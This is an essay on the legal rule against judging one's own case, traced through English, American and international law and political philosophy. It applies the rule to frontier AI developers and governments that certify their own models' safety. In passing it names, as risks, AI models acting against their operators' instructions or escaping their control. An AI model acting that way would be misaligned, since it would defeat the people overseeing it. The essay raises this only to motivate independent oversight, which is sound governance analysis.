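# The rule against judging one's own case and international AI risk regimes

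## What does the rule against judging one's own case say?

Under the legal maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, Latin for "no one is judge in their own case", nobody may decide a case in which they are a party or have a stake in the outcome. Another wording, *nemo potest esse simul actor et iudex*, forbids a person to bring a case and judge it too. The maxim grew up in courts, and people have since invoked it against legislatures, ministries and licensing bodies. It also bears on artificial intelligence, because the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems and the handful of governments that oversee those companies have a large say in deciding whether the systems are safe enough to release.

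### From Rome to Dr Bonham

The classic text is a short decree in Justinian's Code, the sixth-century collection of Roman imperial law. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Enactments of Justinian*, the emperors Valens, Gratian and Valentinian ordered that "no one shall act as judge in his own case" and barred people from interpreting the law for themselves, because it would be very unjust to let anyone rule on their own affair. Scott dates the decree to 378, while the legal historian D. E. C. Yale (1974), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, dates it to 376. The familiar Latin maxims omit the ban on interpreting the law for oneself, which matters because a person who must obey a standard can often escape it by deciding what it means.

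English lawyers reached much the same conclusion through particular disputes. Yale recounts that the earliest writers on English law held that a judgment needs three distinct persons: a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, takes an example from the fifteenth-century jurist Thomas Littleton. On one manor, custom let the lord seize cattle that strayed onto his land and keep them until the owner paid whatever damages the lord himself set. He could demand a hundred pounds for a halfpenny's worth of trampled grass, and Littleton thought such a custom "against reason".

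The leading precedent came in 1610. The College of Physicians in London held a royal charter, confirmed by Parliament, that let it license doctors in the city and punish bad practice. Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, practised there without its licence. The College's four censors examined him, found him unfit, fined him a hundred shillings and told him to stop. He carried on and told them they had no authority over a university doctor. They sent him to prison, and he sued for false imprisonment.

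Bonham won. In *Dr. Bonham's Case*, Chief Justice Sir Edward Coke gave five reasons why the censors had no power to jail him. Most of them rest on the wording of the charter, whose clause on fines and prison covered harmful treatment but not unlicensed practice. The fourth, the one people remember, is that the censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once. They were judges because they gave sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because they received half of the forfeited money.

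Coke then went further and wrote that the common law could void an act of Parliament that was "against common right and reason". That claim did not last in England. William Blackstone, writing shortly before the American Revolution, held that no court could stop Parliament if it plainly made a man judge of his own causes. Modern scholars, Yale notes, tend to read Coke as only interpreting a statute strictly. American judges disagreed on the same point. In 1798, as Orth tells it, Justice Chase of the U.S. Supreme Court cited a law making a man judge in his own cause as something no legislature could rightfully pass. Justice Iredell answered that natural justice has "no fixed standard" and that only a written constitution could supply one. So even in domestic law the rule has needed a basis in reason, custom or a constitutional text, and a sovereign legislature could set it aside.

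### Two reasons for the rule

There are two reasons for the rule against judging one's own case. A judge with something to gain is more likely to get the answer wrong, and the loser has no reason to accept that judge's verdict, even when it is right.

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, points to a passage in which Thomas Hobbes argues against letting either a party to a dispute or an arbitrator with a stake in it act as judge. Hobbes reasons that people presumably act for their own benefit, so nobody is a fit arbitrator in their own cause. Even if one party were perfectly fit, fairness would entitle the other to judge as well, and the quarrel would remain unresolved. An arbitrator who stands to profit from one side's victory has in effect taken a bribe, and "no man can be obliged to trust him".

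The reasons usually lead to the same result, so they are easy to confuse, but two cases show the difference. In the House of Lords' *In re Pinochet* (1999), Lord Browne-Wilkinson recalled that Lord Cottenham, as Lord Chancellor, had upheld a judgment in favour of a canal company, having forgotten that he owned a substantial block of its shares. In 1852 the Lords set his order aside, although Lord Campbell said that no one could suppose the shares had influenced him in the slightest.

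The second case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). A village mayor, sitting as judge, had convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor during Prohibition, and the mayor earned a fee only when he convicted. Ohio argued that Tumey had no grounds for complaint because the evidence clearly showed his guilt and he had received the minimum fine. The Court reversed the conviction, holding that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge regardless of the evidence against him.

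If accuracy were all that mattered, both rulings would look wasteful, since nobody had shown an error in either result. A defender of the accuracy reason can reply that courts cannot see into a judge's mind, so a flat ban prevents more mistakes than case-by-case inquiry would. That may well be true, but it doesn't fully explain Tumey's complaint. He could object that the mayor who tried him was paid to convict him, and that objection did not depend on any statistics about mayors.

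### How large a stake, and whose?

The simplest violation is a judge hearing a lawsuit to which he is a named party. Vermeule treats this as the core of the rule, if it has one, and describes how lawyers have extended the rule beyond it. In an old case close to this core, described by Yale, the mayor of Hereford was punished for hearing a land suit in which he was in substance the claimant, even though the town's charter made him the court's only judge.

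The rule also covers a judge who is not a party but has a financial stake in the result. In Tumey's case, Mayor Pugh collected $12 in costs from each such conviction and nothing from an acquittal. Over about seven months this brought him $696.35 on top of his salary. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the procedure offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict on too little proof or favor the prosecution. It did not ask whether the money had swayed Pugh, and it granted that many mayors would ignore it. The size of the stake matters under this test, whereas in the older English cases any financial interest could undo a decision. If a city collects a $20 fine, a judge who is one of its thousands of taxpayers has an interest too small to disqualify the judge.

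English law long let judges hear their relatives' cases, although relatives are an obvious group to extend the rule to. As Chancellor, Sir Thomas More decided a suit brought by his own son-in-law and ruled against him.

Pugh's court also raised the harder question of whether an institution's interest can disqualify its judge. Half of each liquor fine went to the village, and Pugh, as mayor, was responsible for the village's finances. When a majority of the voters petitioned against the "Liquor Court", he answered that he would run it if the village needed the money and not otherwise. The Court treated this official motive as a second ground for disqualifying him, separate from his personal interest in the $12.

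Forty-five years later, a case arose with the second ground alone. The mayor of Monroeville, Ohio, fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences and gained nothing personally. But his court supplied between 37 and 51 percent of the village's revenue in each of the five years from 1964 to 1968. The village relied on this income enough to hire a management consultant when a new state law threatened it. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that responsibility for the budget could make a mayor as partisan as a fee could. It also held that a new trial before a proper judge would not cure the fault, because the driver was entitled to a neutral judge the first time. The Court distinguished a 1928 case from Xenia, Ohio, where the mayor's tie to the city's finances was too remote to matter because he had one of five seats on a commission and shared the executive work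 with a city manager.

Justice White's dissent in *Ward* still has some force. He wrote that to strike down the whole system, the Court had to assume that every mayor would break his oath, or that enough would to justify a blanket ban. He could assume neither, and preferred to decide case by case. But he treated accuracy as the only issue, and did not explain why a driver should accept a fine from the mayor who manages the village's finances.

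The stake need not be financial. In 1998 the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from arrest in Britain. Amnesty International had joined the appeal to argue for that result. Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, turned out to be an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled. Nobody accused him of actual bias, but the House of Lords set the decision aside and ordered a new hearing. It reasoned that a judge who helps run part of an organisation has an interest in its cause, which disqualifies him automatically, as shares in a company would.

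The appearance of bias can be enough to disqualify a judge. Federal judges in the United States must stand aside whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", whether or not they have any stake. In the Pinochet litigation, one fact that could suggest bias was that Lord Hoffmann's wife had worked in administrative posts at Amnesty since 1977. The Lords did not need to weigh it because they had already disqualified him. Lord Browne-Wilkinson cautioned that the maxim does not strictly apply when a judge merely seems likely to favour a friend, because the judge is not deciding his own cause. People who invoke the maxim tend to omit this caution. In such cases courts apply a separate test of appearances, and they have disagreed on its wording. English judges had asked whether there was a real danger of bias, while Australian judges asked whether a fair-minded and informed member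 of the public would reasonably suspect it.

Lawyers have also applied the maxim to decisions other than court judgments. James Madison used it against majority factions that vote themselves favourable laws. In 1995 the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to the Attorney General's power to certify that a federal employee facing a lawsuit had been acting within the scope of the job, which would have shielded the employee from the suit. Vermeule finds that use highly strained, since the Attorney General was at most helping other federal employees, and he regards the whole maxim as a half-truth that other values often outweigh. The example is still useful because most of the disputed decisions about AI are certifications of some kind, and very few are trials.

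### The five roles in an AI risk regime

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. Most are in the United States or China, so these two countries are the leading powers in the field. People worry that a very capable model could cause severe harm well beyond the country that produced it, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into power grids or banks, or acting against the instructions of the people running it. An AI risk regime is any set of rules, commitments or bodies, binding or voluntary, that aims to limit such harm across borders.

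Such regimes tend to use thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards before releasing a model that could guide someone with basic biology training through making a dangerous virus. Someone then has to test whether a new model can do this, and that test is called an evaluation. Testers might ask the model hundreds of expert questions, or compare how well novices plan laboratory work with and without its help. Finally, someone certifies that the model, or the developer's practice, meets the standard. This is called self-certification when the developer certifies its own model or practice.

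Each of these steps requires judgment. The testers choose how hard to push the model and how long to keep trying. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not draw it out. Somebody also decides which score crosses the line and what "basic training" means. Someone with a stake in the result could lean one way in any of these choices without lying.

A regime therefore contains five roles. Bonham's troubles with the College show that they are older than computers:

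| Role | In an AI risk regime | In Bonham's case |
|---|---|---|
| Write the threshold | State the capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop | The king, by a charter that Parliament confirmed |
| Test | Run the evaluations | The censors, who examined Bonham |
| Certify | Find that a model or practice meets the standard, or fails it | The president and censors, who found him unfit |
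| Decide disputes | Rule on contested results and on what the threshold means | The censors, who overrode his claim that they had no authority over him |
| Impose remedies | Order a delay, a repair, a withdrawal or a penalty | The censors, who fined and jailed him |

The College held four of the five and shared in the proceeds. It did not write its own charter, and a court above it could interpret the charter differently.

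The complaint against AI risk regimes is that the same few companies and states hold several of these roles over themselves. A developer holds three of them if it writes its own threshold, runs its own evaluations and announces that its model has passed. It also holds the other two if nobody outside the company can overrule the announcement or order a delay. Frontier developers have already taken on some of these roles through voluntary commitments. The similar complaint against the leading powers is that their governments want safe AI but also want their own companies to stay ahead, and that they could end up writing the international thresholds and testing the models built at home, without having to answer to anyone when another state objects.

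In the old cases, the College and the mayors judged other people and had a stake in convicting them. A developer that certifies its own model instead has a stake in acquittal, since a failed evaluation can delay a release and cost a great deal of money. The public, rival companies that held back, and countries with no frontier developer lose by a wrong verdict, but they are mostly absent from the proceedings. Both reasons for the rule apply to them. A self-interested tester may miss a real danger, and even when it correctly finds none, outsiders have only its word for it.

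## Does the argument of Hobbes and Locke hold between states?

The College of Physicians judged Dr Bonham, and a royal court then judged the College. A government that thinks a foreign company is about to release a dangerous AI model can complain to that company's government, but it will struggle to find an authority above both governments. So it is fair to ask whether the rule against judging one's own case makes sense among parties with no common authority.

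The seventeenth-century English philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Locke both argued from the state of nature, in which people live with no common government, and concluded that such people need a common judge. They also thought that kings are in a state of nature with one another, but neither called for a judge over kings.

### Hobbes and the second judge

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that even people who sincerely want peace will quarrel about whether somebody did a certain thing and whether their agreement forbade it. Unless they promise to accept someone else's decision, they are "as far from peace as ever". Hobbes gives two reasons, both quoted by Vermeule, why neither party can be the judge. Each would presumably favour itself, and even if one were perfectly fit to judge, it would have to let the other judge too.

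This last step, the parity argument, needs no evidence of bias, which makes it awkward for the leading powers. If the United States government announced that an American model had passed its test for biological risk, and that other countries should rely on the result, then by parity it would have to rely on the Chinese government's announcements about Chinese models. Few people in Washington would accept that. The United States would also have to listen if Brazil or Kenya announced that the American model had failed. A mistake would harm those countries too, so they are parties to the question and have as good a claim to judge the model as the United States does.

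No regime could work if nearly two hundred states each reached a separate verdict, and Hobbes would agree. Because states have equal standing, one state's claim to judge itself fails once every other state makes the same claim. The only solution is a third party that both sides have accepted, so parity doesn't give every small state a veto.

The leading powers could reply that they know how to test a frontier model and most states don't. Hobbes answered a similar argument from Aristotle, who thought nature fitted wiser people to command. Hardly anyone, Hobbes said, is foolish enough to prefer being governed by others. Even if nature did make people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone has to concede equality to get peace. He concluded that nobody entering a peace may keep a right they would refuse to everyone else, and he called people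 who try to do so "arrogant". The word would fit a state that certified its own models and denied other states the same privilege.

On this view, expertise can still make someone a good witness, but it doesn't make them the judge. Hobbes says that a judge who has no reason to believe one party over the other about a fact should rely on a third witness, or a third and a fourth. American and Chinese engineers could be excellent witnesses to what a model can do.

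Hobbes allowed a large exception to these duties, though. He held that they always bind the conscience but not always action, since a man who behaves modestly where nobody else does will "make himself a prey to others". A leading power could therefore say, consistently with Hobbes, that it will accept an outside judge of its models once its rival does. It could not keep refusing after the rival had given adequate security, because Hobbes thought that someone who has that security and still won't comply is seeking war.

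Hobbes says that without a power over both sides, an agreement that rests on trust is void "upon any reasonable suspicion", and each side judges for itself whether its fears are just. Two rivals with an AI agreement would therefore each decide whether the security was adequate, and the agreement would last until one of them concluded, from its own reading of its intelligence reports, that the other was cheating. Even if both had given up judging their own models, each would still judge whether it had good reason to leave.

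### What Locke thought was missing

Locke's state of nature is less frightening than Hobbes's. In Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), people without a government live under a moral law that reason can discover, and each of them may punish those who break it. Locke accepts the objection that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, and that anger makes them punish others too harshly. A man unjust enough to injure his brother, he writes, "will scarce be so just as to condemn himself for it". He therefore considers civil government the proper remedy.

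Later in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke names three things that the state of nature lacks: a settled, known law that people have accepted as their common standard, an impartial judge with authority to apply it, and enough power to carry out a just sentence. These correspond fairly closely to thresholds, rulings and remedies in an AI risk regime.

Locke thought people need a settled law partly because interest makes them unwilling to admit that a law they understand applies to their own case. Most governments would presumably agree that nobody should release a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but they would disagree about how much guidance is too much and who counts as a beginner. A government whose own company is about to release a model has a strong incentive to find that the model falls just short of what is prohibited. States would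 have less room to do this if they had agreed beforehand on a written threshold, including the test and the passing score.

Even when a threshold is precise, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it. Locke says people are too heated in their own cases, and also that "negligence and unconcernedness" make them too remiss in other people's. A state without a frontier developer is therefore not necessarily a good judge, since it may be impartial because it isn't paying attention. Careful testing is expensive, and a country that expects somebody else to do it may approve any model it is given. Besides being impartial, a judge of AI models would need staff, money and a reason to look hard.

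Power is the most uneven of the three. Locke observed that people who commit an injustice will usually defend it by force if they can, which makes punishing them dangerous. If a panel of experts ordered a company in a leading power and a company in a small state to withdraw their models, the leading powers could probably make the small state comply by threatening its trade or its supply of computer chips. Nobody could do the same to a leading power, so it could treat even an honest panel's ruling as optional.

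Locke thought that some judges are worse than none. For him, people share a political society only if they have a common law and a common judge to appeal to. An absolute prince makes the law and carries it out, and nobody can appeal against him, so he remains in a state of nature with his own subjects. They are worse off than they would be with no government, because they have given up the liberty to judge and defend their own rights. Locke mocks the idea that people would protect themselves against polecats and foxes and then "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". A leading power that wrote the thresholds for the whole world, ruled on them and enforced them would supply the law, judge and enforcement that the state of nature lacks, but it would stand to other countries much as the prince stands to his subjects.

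### Why kings get no judge

Hobbes and Locke both used relations between states to answer doubts that anyone had ever lived in a state of nature. Hobbes pointed to kings, who stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Locke wrote that all rulers of independent governments are in a state of nature, whether or not they have made alliances, and that only an agreement to form a single political body would end it.

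Hobbes rejects the case for a world government, though one would expect it to follow from what he and Locke say about individuals. He argues that sovereigns, by standing armed against each other, uphold their subjects' industry, so their subjects don't suffer the misery of individuals without a government. A farmer behind a guarded frontier can plant a crop and expect to harvest it, whereas in Hobbes's state of nature anyone may take the crop and kill him.

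Locke gives no such direct answer, but parts of his treatise help to construct one. He thinks promises bind people even when they have no common judge. A bargain between a Swiss and an Indian in the woods of America binds them both, because keeping faith "belongs to men as men". States can therefore have real obligations to each other without a court. He also thinks that in the state of nature a person who judges badly is answerable to the rest of mankind, which is some protection. His fear of concentrated force would apply to a world government with an army. He says that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands a hundred thousand is much worse off than someone exposed to that of a hundred thousand separate men.

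Hobbes's excuse for sovereigns depends on a fact that frontier AI could change. He lets them remain hostile to each other because their subjects can carry on with ordinary life and work behind the forts. Forts would not stop an engineered virus or software that shut down power grids, and either would damage the subjects' industry. If careless AI development made such events much likelier, Hobbes's excuse would fail for AI, though it might still hold for tariffs and fishing grounds.

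Locke's point about promises applies better between states, and it supports binding agreements on thresholds even where no court exists to enforce them. His point about answering to mankind is weaker, because other states can hold a bad judge to account only if they can see the misjudgment and act on it. A country with no access to the model and nobody trained to test it can't do either.

### Are states enough like people?

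So far, this report has freely applied arguments about individuals to states. Scholars of international relations call this the domestic analogy, the assumption that states without a common government have the same problem as individuals without one and need the same solution.

Hedley Bull, in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), gave the standard case against extending the argument to states. Individuals can't tolerate anarchy because they have to sleep and one blow can kill them, whereas a state never sleeps and usually survives a first attack. Powerful states also have little to fear from the weakest, while Hobbes had said that the weakest man can kill the strongest. And states maintain a good deal of order through diplomacy, shared rules and the balance of power. Bull thought nuclear weapons might be an exception, because they could expose states to the sudden and complete destruction that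 individuals have always faced. It is uncertain whether AI belongs with nuclear weapons in this respect, but anyone who thinks it does has less reason to be reassured by Bull's argument.

His argument also undermines only the remedy, a sovereign over states. It does little to weaken the concern behind it, because a state can be hard to destroy and still judge its own conduct poorly. Some governments, unlike individuals, contain courts, auditors and opposition parties that can help correct self-serving decisions. But these bodies answer to the same public as the government and share most of that public's interests, so they are better at protecting citizens from their government than at protecting foreigners from the government and its public.

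Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), causes more difficulty for the parity argument. He argued that Hobbes's picture fits states only if they are roughly equal in power, can run their affairs independently of one another, and have no reliable grounds to expect cooperation, and he denied that the modern world meets these conditions. If he is right about power, Hobbes's practical reason for conceding equality no longer applies. Hobbes wanted people to treat each other as equals because they would otherwise fight, and any of them might lose. A leading power need not worry much about losing a war to a small state that objects to its testing methods.

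The remaining reason is moral, and Beitz's own view suggests a basis for it. He thought that a state's claim to autonomy, unlike a person's, depends on how it treats the people who live in it. On that view, the equal right to a fair judgment belongs first to the people whom a dangerous model might harm, and their government may represent them well or badly. This is probably a stronger basis for parity than the equality of states, since a virus is no more acceptable when its victims live in a weak country. It also means that giving every government a seat would not automatically satisfy the people with the complaint.

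Immanuel Kant accepted more of the analogy than either critic but stopped short of proposing a world government. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that the trouble with a state of nature comes from the lack of a public authority rather than from bad character. Without one, even well-meaning people each do what seems right to them, and nobody has a reason to defer to anyone else's opinion. He applied this to states as well as individuals. This is a serious argument against the claim that a leading power can judge fairly because its officials are careful and honest. Even if they are, their ruling would still be one country's opinion imposed on others.

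Yet in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) Kant recommended a voluntary federation of states with no power to coerce its members. He argued that states already have lawful constitutions, so others may not force them into a larger one as they might force a lawless individual. He also feared that a single world power would end in despotism. He later described the federation as a congress that states could leave and that would settle their disputes as if by lawsuit. Scholars still argue over whether he saw this as the goal or as a second best on the way to a world republic. Either way, his proposal leaves room for an arrangement between a world government and every state acting alone. States could agree to let a standing panel rule on disputed AI tests while each kept its army and its right to withdraw. The panel would serve as the judge Locke called for, but it could not enforce its rulings, and a state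 under pressure might withdraw.

### Nozick's dominant agency

All of this assumes that the parties will at least discuss a common judge, but the strongest may instead start judging everyone else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick worked out when that would be legitimate. He imagines people in Locke's state of nature who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate a territory, but a few "independents" refuse to join and go on punishing wrongs themselves. Nozick asks whether the agency may stop an independent from punishing one of its clients by a method it considers shoddy.

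Nozick argues that everyone has a right to resist a procedure that is unreliable or unfair, or that nobody has shown to be otherwise. Clients of a protection agency pass this right to the agency, so it may punish anyone who uses a bad procedure on them. It publishes a list of the procedures it trusts. The agency claims no special privilege, since independents, the people who have not joined it, have the same right to judge its procedures. But only the agency is strong enough to act on its judgment every time, which gives it what Nozick calls a de facto monopoly. He acknowledges that it will tend to distrust other people's procedures, "or even the 'same' procedures run by others".

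That is a good description of what leading powers might do with frontier AI. Each could sincerely say that every country is entitled to protect its people from badly tested models. But only the strongest could stop another country from building one, and each power would tend to trust a test run in its own laboratory and doubt the same test run in a rival's.

The resemblance has limits. Nozick is willing to call the agency a state only because nearly everyone in the territory is its client, while the United States and China together govern little more than a fifth of the world's people. There are also two of them, and Nozick has no solution for two groups that each trust their own procedures and think the other's very dangerous. Any procedure for settling the matter may also be disputed. *Anarchy State and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State* compares Nozick's views with those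 of the economist Murray Rothbard, who believed that several honest agencies could suppress outlaw ones together without any of them becoming a monopoly. A coalition of states might restrain a reckless developer in that way, but it would first have to agree on who was reckless.

Nozick also holds that the agency may not stop people from joining a rival agency merely because the rival might grow strong and then attack. He compares this to the usual doctrine that one country may not attack another just because the other is getting stronger. But if the other country's laboratories have built a device that will, with some probability, conquer its neighbour, and the countdown has begun, the neighbour may act even if the probability is low. Unlike growing strength, the device can cause harm without anybody making a further wrong decision.

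Applied to AI, this principle would let a leading power forbid the training of a model that might escape its operators' control, because the harm could follow without the people who trained it making any further decision. It would not let a leading power forbid a model because the model would make another country richer or better armed. Misuse by criminals is harder to classify. Nozick notes that his principle, as first stated, would protect someone who publishes the plans of bank alarm systems, since the robbers still have to decide to rob. By the same reasoning, it would protect a company that released a model useful to terrorists, which many people would take as a reason to reject the principle. And a government that wants to preserve its lead can always describe its ban as a safety measure, and would itself judge whether that description was accurate.

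People who forbid a risky activity for their own security may owe compensation to those they restrict. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy, who might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. In a society that depends on cars, a ban puts him at a serious disadvantage, so the people it makes safer must pay him the difference between the cost of taxis and what his own car would have cost him. People who ban a manufacturer's dangerous process owe him nothing if he has other profitable ones, because he has lost his best option but can still live normally.

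If leading powers barred a country from training frontier models, it would be like the manufacturer as long as it could buy similar services abroad. It would be more like the driver if those models became as ordinary a necessity as cars and the leading powers withheld them or overcharged for them, and those powers would then owe it affordable access.

Nozick's independents can no longer punish clients who wrong them, so the agency must also protect them against its own clients, below cost if they can't afford the fee. By analogy, if the leading powers took away other countries' means of defending themselves against American and Chinese developers, they would have to restrain those developers on the other countries' behalf. This condition is demanding, and it leaves the agency ruling on complaints against its own paying customers. Nozick concedes that the agency might not compensate anyone,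 and says he has assumed that people generally do what morality requires, which is a risky assumption to make about great powers.

Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that even full compensation from the agency could not make up for overriding the independents' right to judge procedures for themselves, as Nozick needs it to. She finds that the compensation either plays no real part in his argument or conflicts with his commitment that nobody may lose their rights without consent. She would drop the idea that individuals have a natural right to enforce justice, and argue that only a public authority can do so without wronging anyone. Applied to states, which have no such authority over them, her criticism means that a leading power does not gain the right to judge by compensating the others, however generously. A country that gave up its own frontier programme in return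 for cheap access to American models might have made a sensible bargain, but it would still have no say in whether those models were safe.

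## Is the rule binding in international law?

States have no government above them, but they sometimes agree to let a third party settle a dispute. They may then disagree about whether they can take part in the decision themselves. Britain and Turkey disagreed about this in 1925, in their dispute over Mosul, a province in the north of what is now Iraq. Their disagreement led to the best-known international ruling on the rule against judging one's own case, issued by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations-era predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

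### The Mosul frontier

British troops occupied Mosul around the end of the First World War, and Britain then governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate. Turkey wanted the province back. The United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012) recount that Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, proposed at the Lausanne peace conference to let the League decide. The Turkish delegate, Ismet Pasha, answered that his government could not let the fate of such a region depend on arbitration. They compromised in Article 3 of the Treaty of Lausanne (1923), which gave Britain and Turkey nine months to agree on a frontier and sent the dispute to the Council of the League if they failed.

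Britain and Turkey failed to agree on the border, and the dispute went to the Council of the League of Nations. The Council was made up of government delegates, including one from Britain. Turkey was not a League member, but its delegate took a seat for this dispute. Under Article 5 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, Council decisions normally had to be unanimous, so either side could apparently block any line it disliked. In September 1924 both governments told the Council they would accept its decision. A year later, after a commission had reported, they disagreed about what they had promised. Britain said the Council was to arbitrate, and Turkey said it could only help the parties agree on a solution. The Council asked the Court what kind of decision it was meant to take, whether the decision had to be unanimous, and whether the parties could vote.

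Turkey declined to appear, saying the questions were political, while Britain sent its Attorney-General. Ten judges gave their opinion on 21 November 1925. They included a former British Lord Chancellor but no Turkish judge.

They held that the Council's decision would be binding. Article 3 was meant to fix a frontier, which has to be a definite line, and when neighbours can't agree on one, only a third party can set it. Under the Covenant the Council could normally only recommend a settlement, but two states were free to promise in advance to treat its recommendation as final.

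The judges kept the unanimity rule but left the votes of Britain and Turkey out of the count, though both countries' delegates could still join the debate and vote. The Covenant already disregarded the parties' votes when the Council reported on a dispute, and the judges applied the same principle. If both parties had to agree, either could veto a decision meant to end the dispute. The Court also invoked the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit".

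When the Council met on 8 December to adopt the opinion, the Turkish delegate, Munir Bey, argued that it could do so only by a unanimous vote that included his own. The Council overruled him. According to The Spectator (1925), the British delegate did not vote, while Munir Bey voted "ostentatiously" but nobody counted his vote. He then said that his powers did not extend to an arbitration.

Eight days later the Council gave almost all of the disputed province to Iraq, on condition that Britain stay responsible for the country for up to 25 years. In June 1926 Turkey accepted the Council's line, slightly altered, by signing a treaty that also gave it a tenth of Iraq's oil royalties for 25 years.

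### Can a rule for judges bind diplomats?

Hersch Lauterpacht, an influential international lawyer who later became a judge, praised the opinion as a determined effort to fulfil the Covenant's purpose. He also called it a "bold piece of judicial legislation" and admitted that it departed from the Covenant's explicit wording.

Valentin Jeutner, a lawyer at Lund University, thinks the Court's interpretation was too bold. In *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), he cites conference records showing that on 23 January 1923 Curzon told the Turks a League decision would have to be unanimous, so the League could decide nothing without their consent. The Spectator dismissed this as an "unfortunate slip". Jeutner treats it as the bargain Turkey accepted, because Curzon later promised that the League would act "in the manner originally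 proposed". He adds that the Court itself had said judges should read an unclear text in the way that burdens the parties least.

Jeutner's sharpest criticism, in Völkerrechtsblog, is that the maxim exists to keep judges impartial in judicial proceedings, whereas the Council consisted of political representatives facing a political dispute. He argues that applying the maxim to politics would be absurd because nobody affected by a measure could vote on it. He also finds it odd that the court invoked the maxim when four of its ten judges came from countries that had recently fought Turkey or helped its enemies.

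He is right that the maxim can't govern political voting in general. A parliament may vote on taxes that its members will pay, and a conference of states may vote on a treaty that will bind them all. But on the Court's reading, two states had given the Council power to make a final ruling on a dispute between them. Delegates who make such a ruling are doing a judge's work, whatever their profession, and a party who takes part has the advantage that the maxim is meant to remove. Munir Bey made a better objection when he complained that the other members were diplomats who ought to stand for their own countries' interests, since excluding the parties does not make the remaining members impartial.

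Jeutner's objection to the maxim therefore doesn't defeat the Court's treatment of the votes, which also rests on the Covenant's own procedure for disputes and on the point that a veto would block a binding decision. But if he is right about what Turkey agreed to, the Court's treatment fails, because there was no binding decision for a veto to block. This leaves a fairly modest presumption that when states let a political body settle a particular dispute for good, the parties' votes don't count unless the treaty provides otherwise.

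The Council did not extend the idea much further. In October 1931 it voted thirteen to one to call on Japan to withdraw its troops in Manchuria, but it treated Japan's single vote as enough to defeat the resolution. It was acting under a different article of the Covenant, which did not exclude the parties' votes.

An AI treaty could raise the same difficulty. Delegates who vote on where to set a threshold for every country's models are doing politics in Jeutner's sense. But a vote on whether one American model has crossed that threshold is much closer to the Council's decision in the Mosul dispute, and it is harder to defend letting the American delegate vote.

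### The rule as a general principle of law

No worldwide treaty applies the rule to every international body. Its main legal basis is the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which lists "general principles of law" among the sources the Court applies, alongside treaties and custom. Judges can use these principles to fill gaps in treaties and custom by borrowing from national law. The UN's International Law Commission set out a two-step test for such borrowing in draft conclusions of 2023. The principle must be common to the world's various legal systems and suitable for transfer to relations between states.

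The rule against judging one's own case easily passes the first step. Patrova Georgieva (2015), in *El principio Nemo iudex in causa sua ante los tribunales internacionales*, traces it through civil-law countries, whose law descends from Rome, and common-law countries. She divides it into two requirements, that a judge be independent and impartial. She compares six international courts and finds that their statutes and case law broadly agree on both. For courts, the rule therefore also passes the second step with little trouble, although states have kept the privilege of appointing a judge ad hoc to hear their own case.

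For other bodies, Jeutner's objection applies to the second step. A principle that suits judges may not suit delegates who openly represent governments. Even where the principle does transfer, states can generally agree to depart from it by treaty, much as Parliament could override Coke. Nobody has shown that it is one of the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty may set aside.

The UN Appeals Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from UN bodies, has applied the rule unusually strictly. In *Dispert & Hoe* and related judgments of October 2019, it considered how the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, handled staff complaints. Employees could challenge a decision before a Staff Appeals Board, but the board only made recommendations. The case was then decided by the IMO's Secretary-General, who represented the employer and had made the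 decision being challenged. The Tribunal held that he could not be a neutral part of the process and that the board should decide cases itself.

Moro (2020), in *The UNAT and the applicability of the principle "nemo iudex in causa sua"*, describes how the reasoning spread. In 2020 the Tribunal sent a case back to the civil aviation agency's appeals board for a binding decision. The weather agency, whose board had the same weakness, was to start using the UN's own employment tribunal as its court of first instance. Moro, a lawyer who advises international civil servants, thinks most international organisations have the same conflict of interest, and hoped that the International Labour Organization's separate tribunal would adopt the same reasoning.

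The judgments rest on the Tribunal's own statute, which lets an agency use the Tribunal only if the agency has a "neutral first instance process" with a written, reasoned decision. The Tribunal was enforcing a condition that the agencies had accepted, which is firmer support than the general principle Moro emphasizes. Its view of what counts as neutral is still useful well beyond shipping: an independent board doesn't make a process neutral if the interested person may ignore its advice. A frontier developer has the same structure as the IMO if its chief executive makes the decisions and its safety committee can only recommend, although no tribunal has the power to rule on it.

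### Abstention in the Security Council

The UN Charter contains a version of the rule. During the negotiations, the United States and Britain wanted any Security Council member involved in a dispute to abstain from voting on it, even when the Council was considering force. The Soviet Union wanted no such limit on the veto. They compromised in Article 27(3), which says that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", but only on decisions about peaceful settlement. These decisions fall mostly under Chapter VI of the Charter. When the Council considers sanctions or military action under Chapter VII, a permanent member may vote on its own case and veto the decision.

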